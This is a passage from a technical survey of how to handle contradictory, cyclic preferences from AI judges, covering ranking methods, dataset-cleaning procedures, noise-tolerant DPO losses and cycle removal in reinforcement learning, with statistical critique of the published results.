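Ties also affect the methods differently. The judge that can't detect small differences ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. HodgeRank can record each tie as a difference of zero, which gives A, B and C scores of 0.33, 0 and −0.33. If the program treats ties as missing comparisons, nothing connects B to the others and its score is arbitrary. Bradley–Terry can count a tie as half a win for each side, which puts arrows in both directions between the tied responses. This graph is then strongly connected, so the fit gives finite scores of 0.76, 0 and −0.76 without regularization.

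Butler and Whelan point out that half-wins violate the model's assumptions but can work well if the goal is only to estimate strengths. Other versions of the model include ties explicitly. In one that Hunter describes, the judge estimates the difference between two responses with some error and calls a tie if the estimate is below a threshold. This plausibly describes a language model told to call close pairs a tie. A threshold fitted on a single prompt would be very uncertain, but a developer could estimate one threshold from many prompts.

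Hunter also describes a model that multiplies the home team's strength by a constant θ to account for home advantage. The response shown first could be treated as the home team. Estimating θ across many prompts could then correct for an average position bias with one call per pair instead of two, but it couldn't correct for a bias that varies from prompt to prompt.

If the judge is more confident in some verdicts than others, weighting them by confidence can break a cycle without deleting any. In the earlier example, the judge is 90% confident in A over B, 85% in B over C and 60% in C over A. Replacing each *Y* with the difference between the two probabilities gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The net totals are 0.6 for A, −0.1 for B and −0.5 for C, and the advantages are 1.32, −0.22 and −1.10. Deleting the weakest verdict and counting net wins gives advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Both methods produce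 the same order, but the first also reflects the judge's uncertainty about A and C. Wu and colleagues use confidence similarly, counting a clear preference twice and a strong one three times in their Bradley–Terry fit.

Averaging confidence can also overrule a majority. If A beats B and C 51% of the time each, and B always beats C, the net totals are 0.04 for A, 0.98 for B and −1.02 for C. HodgeRank puts B first although A beats it more often than not. The graph has no cycle, so a method based on deletion would keep the order A, B, C. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem that the averaged order and the Kemeny ranking can differ in any way, except that each must place the other's best response above the other's worst. The averaged order suits a developer who wants responses that win by large margins, while the Kemeny ranking suits one who cares only which response wins each pair.

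Repeated judgements help the fit only if the verdicts vary. When a judge splits its votes on a pair, the graph gains arrows in both directions, and enough split pairs make the Bradley–Terry fit finite without regularization. If the judge repeats every verdict exactly, the graph doesn't change, so a fit that needed regularization still does.

HodgeRank can represent repeated votes as differences between vote shares or as log-odds. With log-odds, preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly leave no remainder, whereas yes-or-no verdicts leave one even for a perfect order. But a unanimous vote has infinite log-odds, so the program must first add a small count to each side. Log-odds can also leave a remainder when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, where A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 60%, about a third of the variation in log-odds is left over.

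## Cleaning a preference dataset before training on it

The scoring methods above suit a program that needs one number per response. DPO trains on pairs instead, so a developer whose stored judgements contradict each other has to decide which pairs to train on. The cleaning happens once, before training, so it can use slower methods than would be practical inside a training loop.

Four published procedures clean a preference dataset before training: ContraSolver, PGED, REPAIR and ELSPR. All of them need several comparisons among responses to the same prompt. A dataset with only one comparison per prompt contains no cycles, however many of its labels are wrong.

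### Four procedures, step by step

Zhang, Yin and Wan designed ContraSolver for a model that judges its own responses. Each arrow's weight is the probability the model gives to the response it prefers. The program builds a second graph, starting from the most confident judgements:

1. Choose the most confident judgements that connect all the responses in a tree, ignoring the direction of the arrows.
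2. Go through the remaining judgements, starting with the least confident. If one would complete a cycle in the new graph, mark it as contradictory and save the other judgements in that cycle.
3. Go through what is left, starting with the most confident. Discard judgements that the new graph already implies, and add the first one that it doesn't.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no judgements remain.
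5. Train the model by DPO on the saved judgements.

Suppose the judge is least confident that E beats B in the five-response graph. Once the new graph contains a path from B to E, such as B over C and C over E, the program marks E over B as contradictory and saves the pairs on that path. It never trains on A's four wins, because they are not part of any cycle. For the same reason, a prompt with fully consistent judgements supplies no training pairs.

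PGED, from Hu and colleagues, adds up the arrows from several judges, deletes a feedback arc set, and ranks each response by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows. After PGED deletes the arrow from E to B, A can reach four responses, B three, C two, D one and E none, which gives the ranking A, B, C, D, E. For fine-tuning, PGED keeps only the top response for each prompt.

REPAIR, from Liu, Guo and colleagues, replaces the original judgements with a new set:

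1. For each response, subtract losses from wins and divide by the number of comparisons.
2. Rank the responses by this win-loss rate.
3. Write out every pair that the ranking puts in order, including pairs the judge never compared.

ELSPR, from Yu and colleagues, uses a similar ranking but only as a filter:

1. Find the strongly connected components.
2. Count the wins of each response in a component.
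3. Replace the arrows inside the component with new ones that run from higher to lower counts, treating equal counts as ties.
4. Keep the original judgements that agree with the rebuilt graph and discard the rest.

ELSPR and REPAIR both rank A first in the five-response graph, followed by B and C tied, then D and E tied. ELSPR discards the judge's preference for E over B because it contradicts this order. It also discards B over C and D over E because the order treats those pairs as ties. REPAIR outputs the seven pairs that ELSPR keeps and adds B over E, the reverse of the judge's verdict.

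| Procedure | Deletes | Reverses | Adds | Training data from the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraSolver | All but the judgements that contradict a weaker one | Nothing | Nothing | Two or three pairs, such as B over C and C over E |
| PGED | A feedback arc set, then all but the top response | Nothing | Nothing | Response A |
| REPAIR | Pairs with equal rates | Judgements that contradict the ranking | Pairs the judge never compared | Eight pairs |
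| ELSPR | Judgements that disagree with the rebuilt graph | Nothing | Nothing | Seven pairs |

In a simple three-way cycle, all the win counts are equal, so ELSPR discards all three judgements and REPAIR outputs no pairs. PGED deletes one judgement and keeps the resulting ranking, which may be arbitrary.

### Judges trained on cleaned data

REPAIR and ELSPR both prepare data for training a judge, so their experiments test whether cleaning produces a better judge. Any benefit to a policy would have to come later, through that judge's verdicts.

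Yu and colleagues collected Qwen2.5-Max's judgements of responses from 14 language models and used them to train a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. ELSPR cut the data by 19%, from 146,510 judgements to 119,325. The average share of responses inside cyclic components fell from 64.28% for judges trained on the raw data to 50.50% for judges trained on the cleaned data. Agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

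Having less data doesn't explain the improved consistency. Yu and colleagues also trained judges after discarding a random 20% of the data. When they tested each judge on the question set its training data came from, the average share of responses in cyclic components was 59.9% with the raw data, 60.1% after random deletion and 46.7% after ELSPR.

The cleaned judges were also more consistent than their teacher, Qwen2.5-Max, but the teacher agreed with people more often, at 68.9%.

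For REPAIR, Liu, Guo and colleagues used human comparisons of summaries, with about six comparisons per text. The original labels were fairly consistent, so the researchers added noise by reversing a random 10% of them. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on 200 texts.

| Training data for the judge | Subsets of five without a cycle (%) | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 64.3 |
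| Noisy labels | 91.9 | 70.3 |
| Noisy labels after REPAIR | 95.4 | 70.1 |
| The same, plus questions that reverse the relation | 95.2 | 69.7 |

Training on the noisy labels produced all the gain in agreement and most of the gain in consistency. Only 87.6% of five-item subsets in the noisy data were free of cycles, so the trained judge was already more consistent than its labels. Training fits one model to thousands of comparisons, which averages out many random errors even without cleaning.

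In both experiments, consistency improved much more than agreement with people. One reason is that cycle measures magnify rare errors. If errors are independent, REPAIR's improvement from 91.9% to 95.4% corresponds to a drop in the flip rate from about 1.4% to 0.8%. Even if every avoided error had been a disagreement with people, agreement would have risen by only about 0.6 points. A test on 200 texts, with six comparisons each, has a standard error of more than one point, so it could easily miss such a gain.

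Another reason is that cleaning can remove contradictions without making the labels more accurate. In the earlier example of the overrated response, the true order is A, B, C, D, E, but the judge prefers E to A, B and C. ELSPR discards one of these wrong judgements, E over A, along with two correct ones, C over D and D over E. The remaining judgements are consistent, but the share of wrong labels barely changes, from three in ten to two in seven. A judge trained on them would learn to overrate E's features without contradicting itself.

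### Policies trained on cleaned data

ContraSolver and PGED have both supplied data for training policies. Most models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of the gains are mainly of historical interest.

Zhang, Yin and Wan had Llama-2-7B-chat judge its own responses and then trained it by DPO on different, equally sized selections of the resulting pairs. The first three columns below give the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests in three test sets. The last column gives the percentage of positive continuations when the model had to finish film reviews positively.

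| Pairs for DPO | SafeEdit | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 | 65.8 | 62.0 | 52.7 |
| Random | 56.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 | 79.5 |
| Most confident | 63.0 | 86.0 | 83.0 | 80.3 |
| ContraSolver | 68.4 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 87.2 |

Choosing the most confident pairs produced 20 of the 24 points gained on AdvBench and 21 of the 22 gained on MaliciousInstruct. ContraSolver added more on SafeEdit and the film reviews, 5 to 7 points. With Vicuna-7B, another early model, it beat random selection by 5 points on SafeEdit but only 0.6 on AdvBench. The comparison shows that ContraSolver chose useful pairs, but it doesn't show that cycles caused the harm, because no policy was trained on all the pairs left after deleting the contradictory ones.

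After training, the share of SafeEdit training prompts with a cycle fell from 13.3% to 10.4% for Llama and from 30.6% to 18.9% for Vicuna. The researchers measured this on the same responses that supplied the training pairs, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones. Zhang, Yin and Wan also note that the method's central assumption, that more confident preferences are more reliable, has not been scientifically validated.

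The clearest test of deletion in PGED is the earlier experiment in which three small judges chose the best of ten responses and no model was trained. In the first version by Hu and colleagues, deletion added 1.18 points to the average score. In the version published in 2026, the average is still 54.87 without deletion but 56.98 with it, so the apparent benefit rose to 2.11 points.

This benefit may come partly from PGED's ranking rule. All the responses in a cycle can reach one another, so they have the same reach count, and the program breaks the tie by label. If the version without deletion used the same rule, deletion was needed mainly to make the rule work.

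The 2026 version also compares deletion with fitted scores, using Qwen2-72B as the only judge. The average score across the five benchmarks was 55.02 with deletion, 53.88 with a Bradley–Terry fit and 53.63 with Elo ratings. Deletion's whole lead over Bradley–Terry came from HumanEval, where it scored 68.90 to Bradley–Terry's 62.83, a difference of about ten of the 164 programming problems. On the other four benchmarks, Bradley–Terry averaged 0.1 points higher.

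Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to imitate one chosen response for each of 5,000 prompts, which had eight responses each. They then scored the resulting policies with a reward model.

| Response chosen for each prompt | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.07 | 62.37 |
| Random | 66.14 | 61.30 |
| Longest | 66.65 | 62.52 |
| ContraSolver's choice | 66.66 | 62.85 |
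| PGED's choice | 67.17 | 63.50 |

PGED scored highest for both models, but picking the longest response, which needs no judge, scored within 0.52 points of it for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral. The 2026 version reports win rates for Llama on four other benchmarks, where PGED beat the longest response by 1.6 to 3.5 points. Neither comparison includes the three judges' pooled choice without deletion, so the gains could come entirely from using three judges.

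Yeh and Li (2025) tested data cleaning more broadly in *Clean First, Align Later*. They applied 13 cleaning methods, none based on cycles, to four preference datasets and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset. In 30 of the 52 method-dataset combinations, the policy's average reward was lower than when it was trained on the original data.

Only one method improved the average reward on all four datasets. It removed a pair if more than half of six public reward models disagreed with the label. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, this raised the average reward from 6.32 to 8.48, while reversing the labels of those pairs instead lowered the average to 3.18. In Yeh and Li's results, removal beat reversal in 16 of the 20 possible comparisons. Because a reward model did the scoring, the results may favor data that other reward models selected, but this wouldn't explain why reversal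 did so much worse than removal.

These results support discarding suspicious judgements, as ELSPR does, rather than reversing them, as REPAIR does. They also show that a plausible filter can easily make a policy worse, so a developer should train another policy on the uncleaned data for comparison.

### What cleaning loses and what it invents

The amount of data lost may matter less than the kind. In ELSPR's random control, a judge lost a fifth of its data with little effect on consistency. But ELSPR's own filter drops judgements between responses with equal win counts. Close pairs are more likely to have equal counts, so the filter removes many of the hard cases. In the five-response graph, it drops B over C and D over E, two correct judgements about neighbors in the ranking.

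This can matter later because a policy's responses to one prompt are often similar, and a judge trained mostly on clear differences has been trained on few similar pairs. Yu and colleagues tested their judges on responses from seven language models, where large differences in quality are probably more common.

Some of the discarded cases may also be real disagreements, since Yu and colleagues cite agreement as low as 65.7% between human annotators on open-ended tasks.

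Deleting cycles from each judge's graph separately also loses information, because the other judges may support a judgement that looks wrong in one graph. In a test that ranked 30 language models, Hu and colleagues obtained an average correlation of 72.50 (out of 100) with a public leaderboard when they pooled several judges' graphs and then deleted cycles. Pooling without deletion gave 70.72, and deleting cycles from each graph before combining the rankings gave only 67.27.

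REPAIR avoids losing data by inferring extra pairs from the ranking. This turned 14,800 comparisons into 30,900, but the extra labels add no new evidence about the responses, and they reproduce the ranking's mistakes.

Suppose H is the worst of eight responses, and the judge has compared it only with G and wrongly preferred H. H's win-loss rate is 1, the highest possible. If A is the only other unbeaten response, REPAIR labels H as preferred to B, C, D, E, F and G, so one wrong judgement produces six wrong labels. PGED's rule limits the damage in this case, because H can reach only G and any responses that G beats. But if the judge wrongly preferred H to a strong response, H's reach count would rise much more.

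A developer using REPAIR can reduce this risk by requiring a minimum number of comparisons per response or by giving invented pairs less weight in training. Neither precaution helps if the judge consistently overrates the response.

### Training on a whole acyclic graph

After cleaning, DPO still treats each pair separately. GraphDPO, introduced by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, trains on all the responses to a prompt together. It uses DPO's implicit reward, *s* = β log(π/π_ref), and compares each response with everything below it in the graph:

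$$\ell_i = -s_i + \log \sum_{k \,\in\, \{i\} \cup \text{below}(i)} e^{s_k}$$

This is the negative log-probability of choosing response *i* from the set of *i* and all the responses it beats. The loss for the prompt is the average of these terms over the responses that beat at least one other. With two responses, it is the ordinary DPO loss.

In one of the paper's examples, a policy writes eight programs. Two pass every test, three pass 60% of the tests, and three pass none. The graph has three layers, with no arrows within a layer. Its 21 arrows connect each of the two best programs to the six below it, and each middle program to the three that pass no tests.

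At the start of training, all the implicit rewards are zero. Before averaging, the gradient raises the reward of each of the best programs with a strength of 0.86 and that of each middle program with a strength of 0.46, and it lowers the reward of each failing program with a strength of 1.04. A response at the bottom gets the strongest push because every response above it contributes. If the judge wrongly places a good response there, GraphDPO strongly lowers its reward when it should raise it.

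The experiments used two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and eight responses per prompt. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and on APPS, a programming benchmark.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.59 | 84.00 | 68.67 |
| DPO on the best and worst response | 87.05 | 82.70 | 68.35 |
| PRO, which needs a strict ranking | 88.82 | 82.30 | 68.84 |
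| GraphDPO | 92.42 | 87.40 | 72.93 |

Adding a known correct solution to each graph raised GraphDPO's scores to 92.75, 88.87 and 73.76. GraphDPO's gain over PRO probably comes partly from handling ties, since PRO has to rank equally good responses one above another. The DPO baseline used one pair from each group of eight, so the experiment doesn't compare GraphDPO with DPO trained on all the available pairs.

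The mathematics results also provide little evidence about deep graphs, because each answer is either right or wrong and the graph never has more than two layers. On APPS, GraphDPO improved on the original model by 16.8 points for prompts listed as having two layers, 25.9 for three and 36.2 for four or more. But only 47% of the 400 prompts had at least two layers, so about 212 of the 329 prompts listed under two must be ones where all eight programs tied. Those prompts may have been too easy or too hard to leave much room for improvement, which would exaggerate the benefit of depth.

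GraphDPO assumes that its input preferences are transitive. This is guaranteed in its experiments because exact answers and test results give each response a score, but preferences from a pairwise judge may contain cycles. If a three-way cycle remains, each response is compared only with the one it beats, and the loss becomes ordinary DPO on three conflicting pairs.

Deleting a feedback arc set isn't quite enough preparation either. Deleting E over B leaves the five-response graph with no arrow between B and E, but B still beats C and C beats E. A transitive graph must therefore include B over E, so filling in the implied pairs reverses the deleted arrow. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest giving uncertain arrows less weight, but they didn't test weighted arrows or noisy human preferences.

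### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Another approach keeps every pair and changes the loss. The simplest version, conservative DPO or cDPO, trains on each pair mostly in its recorded direction and partly in reverse, with weights 1 − ε and ε. Here ε is the assumed flip rate. Robust DPO goes further and corrects for the average effect of the flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss as

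$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{chosen}, \text{rejected}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{rejected}, \text{chosen})}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

where *L* is the ordinary DPO loss. If random error reverses each label with probability ε, the extra terms cancel on average and leave the loss for the correct labels. At a flip rate of one half, the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information. The guide suggests that values between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation noise.

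Neither loss resolves a cycle. Let Δ be the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Swapping the two responses adds exactly Δ to the DPO loss, so the robust loss can also be written as

$$L_{\text{robust}} = L(\text{chosen}, \text{rejected}) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\Delta$$

The values of Δ around a cycle always sum to zero, so the correction cancels out. A three-way cycle therefore has the same total loss under robust DPO as under ordinary DPO, and the minimum is still at equal rewards. The correction in cDPO cancels out in the same way.

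In a larger graph, the correction depends only on each response's net wins. For the five-response graph, robust DPO pushes A up and D and E down more strongly, but its correction does not help separate B from C or flag the preference for E over B as suspicious.

A single flip rate is also unrealistic, since judges make more mistakes on close pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore introduces a loss, FA-DPO, in which the chance of a flip depends on the example. This lets training rely less on doubtful comparisons.

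*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO, 2026) learns a reliability weight for each comparison while it trains the policy. A weight of 1 treats the label as correct, as DPO does, and a weight of 0 treats it as reversed. A penalty discourages low weights, so RW-DPO discounts a label only when there is enough evidence against it. That evidence can come from what the policy has learned on other prompts, so RW-DPO can find suspicious labels even when each prompt has only one comparison. In a cycle, it could in principle discount one judgement and keep the others.

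When the researchers reversed 10% to 30% of the labels, RW-DPO's win rate didn't fall as they reversed more. RW-DPO also beat ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. Those labels may already have contained errors, or the method may help for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.

RW-DPO also has difficulty with close pairs. The paper proves that, with one annotation per comparison, finding every reversed label requires a difference in quality that grows with log *n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons. For 10,000 comparisons, log *n* is about 9.2. If the required difference in Bradley–Terry scores were exactly 9.2, a judge following the model would choose the better response 99.99% of the time. Many pairs in a real dataset are much closer, and one label is not enough to distinguish an error from an unusual but honest preference on those pairs. Collecting more judgements on them would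 help more than changing the loss.

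## Removing cycles inside a reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses at every step, so a developer can't clean the judge's verdicts in advance. Any repair has to happen after the verdicts and before the policy update, for every prompt, without anyone checking the result. Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR) removes cycles by deleting verdicts. *Taming the Judge* introduced the method in October 2025 as Deconflicted Graph Rewards, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues renamed it when they revised the paper as *Voting with the Graph*.

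### From verdicts to an update

TCR builds on Pref-GRPO, the method for training image generators on win rates. Pref-GRPO aims to stop GRPO from magnifying trivial differences. Suppose a scoring model gives three images 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.008, gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as for scores of 0, 50 and 100. *Pref-GRPO* calls this an illusory advantage, and shows that the size of the gradient is inversely proportional to the standard deviation. Win rates usually vary much more within a group than raw scores do. The paper reports gains of 5.84% overall on UniGenBench, its own benchmark of 600 image prompts, including 12.69% on rendering text and 12.04% on logical reasoning.

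TCR adds a repair step before computing the rewards:

1. The policy writes *G* responses to a prompt.
2. The judge compares every pair and calls a win, a loss or a tie.
3. The program draws an arrow for each win. Ties produce no arrow.
4. The program ranks the responses with the Eades–Lin–Smyth heuristic and deletes every arrow that points backward in that ranking.
5. Each response's reward is its net wins on the remaining arrows.
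6. The program subtracts the group's mean, divides by the standard deviation plus a tiny constant, and updates the policy.

Only the fourth step changed between versions, from exhaustive search on small groups to the heuristic. A diagram in the revision shows a simpler rule, which sorts the responses once by net wins and deletes every preference that contradicts that order. These three procedures can give the policy different rewards for the same verdicts.

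TCR leaves the update unchanged, so it works with any optimizer that compares responses within a group. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used it with GRPO and with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant that limits each update according to the probability of the whole response rather than that of each token.

If the verdicts contain no cycle, the heuristic deletes nothing, so TCR changes the rewards only in groups with a cycle, apart from a difference in how it treats ties. Pref-GRPO's formula counts wins, while TCR counts wins minus losses. Both give the same advantages when there are no ties, but ties can make them differ even when the verdicts are consistent. This difference complicates the experimental results.

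### Rewards for the five-response graph

In the five-response graph, E beats B, but every other verdict fits the order A, B, C, D, E. Deleting the verdict for E over B changes the net wins from 4, 0, 0, −2 and −2 to 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3. Deleting only that verdict is the best case for TCR, but the heuristic does so only if it places B ahead of C. Otherwise it deletes two verdicts. The table gives the advantages for each outcome. The last column is the sum of squared differences from the advantages an error-free judge would have produced.

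| Verdicts deleted | A | B | C | D | E | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, if the judge had made no error | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1.41 | 0 |
| None | 1.83 | 0 | 0 | −0.91 | −0.91 | 0.96 |
| E over B | 1.63 | 0.41 | 0 | −0.82 | −1.22 | 0.19 |
| B over C, E over B | 1.63 | 0 | 0.41 | −0.82 | −1.22 | 0.76 |
| B over C, B over D | 1.75 | −0.88 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.88 | 3.18 |
| B over C, D over E | 1.69 | −0.42 | 0.42 | −1.27 | −0.42 | 2.83 |

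Deleting only E over B removes about four fifths of the error. An exact search always finds this deletion. If the heuristic breaks ties at random, it chooses the same deletion half the time and each of the last three rows a sixth of the time. Its average squared error is then 1.22, which is worse than deleting nothing.

The simpler rule in the diagram has an average error of 0.76 on this graph. It always deletes the preference for E over B, because E has fewer net wins than B, but it orders B and C arbitrarily, and does the same with D and E. These figures come from a single small graph and assume that E over B is the judge's only mistake. Even so, exact search is fast enough for groups of eight that there is no reason to tolerate the simpler rule's errors in a training loop.

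### Advantages created by a tie-break

An exact search doesn't help TCR choose which verdict to delete from a three-way cycle, because deleting any one of the three breaks the cycle. The choice still matters, because it determines which response gets an advantage of 1.22, which gets 0 and which gets −1.22. Using win rates instead leaves the policy unchanged, since all three responses have the same win rate.

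A judge that consistently preferred A to B, B to C and A to C would produce net wins of 2, 0 and −2. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these also become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The policy therefore receives the same advantages from an arbitrary order as from three preferences that agree, so the repair itself creates another illusory advantage.

The same can happen in larger groups. Suppose five responses form a circle in which each beats the next two. Every response has two wins and two losses, so the graph gives no basis for preferring any of them. Removing every cycle takes at least three deletions. One choice of three leaves net wins of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, which give the same advantages as a perfect ranking of five responses.

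Win rates can create illusory advantages too. Eight responses can't all have the same number of wins, because each would need 3.5. In the most contradictory tournaments of this size, four responses have four wins and four have three. GRPO turns that difference of one win into advantages of 1 and −1.

Suppose the judge in the three-way cycle made a single mistake and one of the three possible orders is correct. Leaving the responses tied gives a squared error of 3. Deleting a verdict at random gives an error of 0 a third of the time and 9 otherwise, for an average of 6, which is twice the error of leaving them tied.

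Random tie-breaks favor no response on average, so over many prompts they add noise to training without pushing it in a particular direction. A fixed rule can add bias. Many programs break ties by taking the first item in a list. If the list follows the order in which the policy finished its responses, short responses will tend to come first. In a three-way cycle, the heuristic would then always give the first response an advantage of 1.22, while the other two would average −0.61. Over many cycles, this would train the policy to write shorter responses, even if the judge's preferences didn't depend on length. Shuffling each group before the repair removes this bias and leaves only noise.

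A better solution is to find every smallest set of deletions, compute the net wins after each, and average them before standardizing. The average is zero for every response in the three-way cycle and in the circle of five. The five-response graph has only one smallest set, so it still gets the full correction. For groups of eight, this adds very little computation.

Developers can also skip the division by the standard deviation, as the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO does. The rewards from a repaired three-way cycle would then be 1, 0 and −1, half as large as the 2, 0 and −2 from three consistent verdicts. The order would still be arbitrary, but it would affect the policy less.

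The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) suggests choosing a distribution over responses when the cycle reflects a real preference, because choosing a single response would break the cycle arbitrarily. Zero advantages do part of this, because the policy keeps its current mixture of A, B and C. But they don't move the policy toward the best mixture, which self-play tries to do.

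### What the training experiments found

Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained two policies on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used GRPO for Qwen3-14B and GSPO for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B judged the responses during training, and other models scored the finished policies.

They compared TCR with four other sources of reward:

- **Separate scores.** The judge scores each response from 1 to 10.
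- **One ranking.** The judge ranks the whole group in a single call.
- **Win rates.** The program counts wins as in Pref-GRPO and deletes nothing.
- **Elo ratings.** The program processes the same verdicts one at a time, up to 100 times over.

The benchmarks were Arena-Hard, the set of difficult prompts from earlier sections; MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations; and WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks. This table is for the 14-billion-parameter policy and, like the others, gives the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds.

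| Reward | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 7.31 ± 0.04 | 6.74 ± 0.11 | 7.95 ± 0.02 |
| Separate scores | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 7.93 ± 0.07 | 7.39 ± 0.12 | 8.12 ± 0.08 |
| One ranking | 49.4 ± 1.2 | 7.33 ± 0.15 | 7.44 ± 0.10 | 8.24 ± 0.05 |
| Win rates | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 7.58 ± 0.11 | 7.10 ± 0.19 | 8.44 ± 0.04 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 7.87 ± 0.06 | 6.79 ± 0.11 | 8.32 ± 0.04 |
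| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 8.06 ± 0.10 | 7.54 ± 0.34 | 8.56 ± 0.05 |

The 8-billion-parameter policy gave similar results, except that win rates came slightly ahead of TCR on WritingBench.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.2 ± 0.6 | 6.58 ± 0.06 | 5.64 ± 0.08 | 7.65 ± 0.01 |
| Separate scores | 50.2 ± 1.1 | 7.32 ± 0.13 | 6.43 ± 0.10 | 7.86 ± 0.04 |
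| One ranking | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 7.38 ± 0.06 | 6.61 ± 0.35 | 8.11 ± 0.04 |
| Win rates | 51.9 ± 0.8 | 6.89 ± 0.16 | 6.66 ± 0.19 | 8.39 ± 0.04 |
| Elo ratings | 50.9 ± 1.5 | 7.31 ± 0.10 | 6.63 ± 0.22 | 8.19 ± 0.07 |
| TCR | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 7.46 ± 0.08 | 6.79 ± 0.08 | 8.37 ± 0.04 |

TCR had the best overall record for both policies. On Arena-Hard, its lead over win rates was 1.3 points for the larger policy and 0.6 for the smaller one. The overall Arena-Hard score averages three categories, and the lead came mainly from one of them.

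| Policy | Code | Mathematics | Writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TCR minus win rates | +4.2 | +0.2 | −0.5 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, TCR minus win rates | +2.1 | −1.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

The larger policy's whole gain comes from code. This partly fits the idea that TCR removes noise, because code usually has a right answer and a cycle in preferences between programs is almost certainly a mistake. But the same is true of mathematics, where the larger policy gained almost nothing and the smaller one scored 46.0, slightly below its score before training.

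### Whether the gains are larger than chance

With five seeds per method, the standard test for a difference between two means gives

$$t = \frac{52.9 - 51.6}{\sqrt{(1.1^2 + 1.0^2)/5}} \approx 2.0$$

The usual threshold for *t* with samples of this size is about 2.3, so the overall gain on Arena-Hard isn't statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.8 points. If the true gain is 1.3 points, a reliable test would need about a dozen seeds per method. For the smaller policy, *t* is only 1.0.

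Some of the other gains are clearer. For the larger policy, TCR's lead over win rates on code has a *t* of 4.4, which remains significant after correcting for all 14 comparisons between the two. On the first turn of MT-Bench, *t* is about 7 for both policies. These tests account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of questions, and MT-Bench has only 80 conversations. Even so, the policies trained with TCR probably did better on these measures than those trained on win rates.

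These gains may not come from removing cycles, however. Win rates did unusually badly on the first turn of MT-Bench. Elo ratings, which use the same verdicts without deleting any, closed 60% of the gap between win rates and TCR for the larger policy and 74% for the smaller one. Separate scores did about as well as Elo, so win rates seem to have had some weakness besides cycles on this benchmark.

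### Ties as another explanation

Pref-GRPO's formula counts only wins, so it treats a tie the same as a loss, which may be a weakness. In the earlier example, A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. There is no cycle, so TCR deletes nothing. The formula then gives A, B and C advantages of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so B scores the same as C even though only C lost a comparison. Using wins minus losses would give 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

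Ties probably affected more groups than cycles did. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-32B called a tie on about 8% of pairs. If ties fall on pairs at random, about 39% of groups of four and 90% of groups of eight would contain at least one. The same judge's cycle rate was 6.3% for groups of four, using the prompt that apparently produced the main results. Under the model of independent errors, the rate would be about 37% for groups of eight, the largest size that Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe using. Both tie and cycle rates could be higher in training, where the responses all come from one policy and are harder to tell apart.

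If the win-rate baseline followed Pref-GRPO's formula, it differed from TCR in two ways, because TCR both deletes verdicts and counts losses. Counting a tie as half a win for each response would have removed the second difference. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains tool-using agents to avoid unsafe actions, scores ties this way. Its judge compares all six pairs among four attempts, and each attempt's reward is its number of wins plus half its number of ties. This reward always equals half the net wins plus a constant, so after standardizing it gives the same advantages as net wins.

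The cleanest test of deletion is a comparison between HodgeRank and TCR, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues included for another reason. They trained a policy on HodgeRank scores, which give the same advantages as net wins when the judge has compared every pair. This holds even with ties, because their version records a tie as a difference of zero. The only difference between the two methods is therefore that TCR deletes verdicts before computing net wins.

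| Reward | Arena-Hard, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|
| Win rates | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Deleting a random verdict from each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reversing a random verdict in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

TCR beat HodgeRank by 0.4 points, with a confidence interval from about −1.1 to 1.9. If the point estimates are right, about two thirds of TCR's gain over win rates came from counting losses and one third from deletion. Neither estimate is reliable on its own, and detecting a true difference of 0.4 points would take roughly 110 seeds per method. Deletion may still help, but probably by less than the headline figure.

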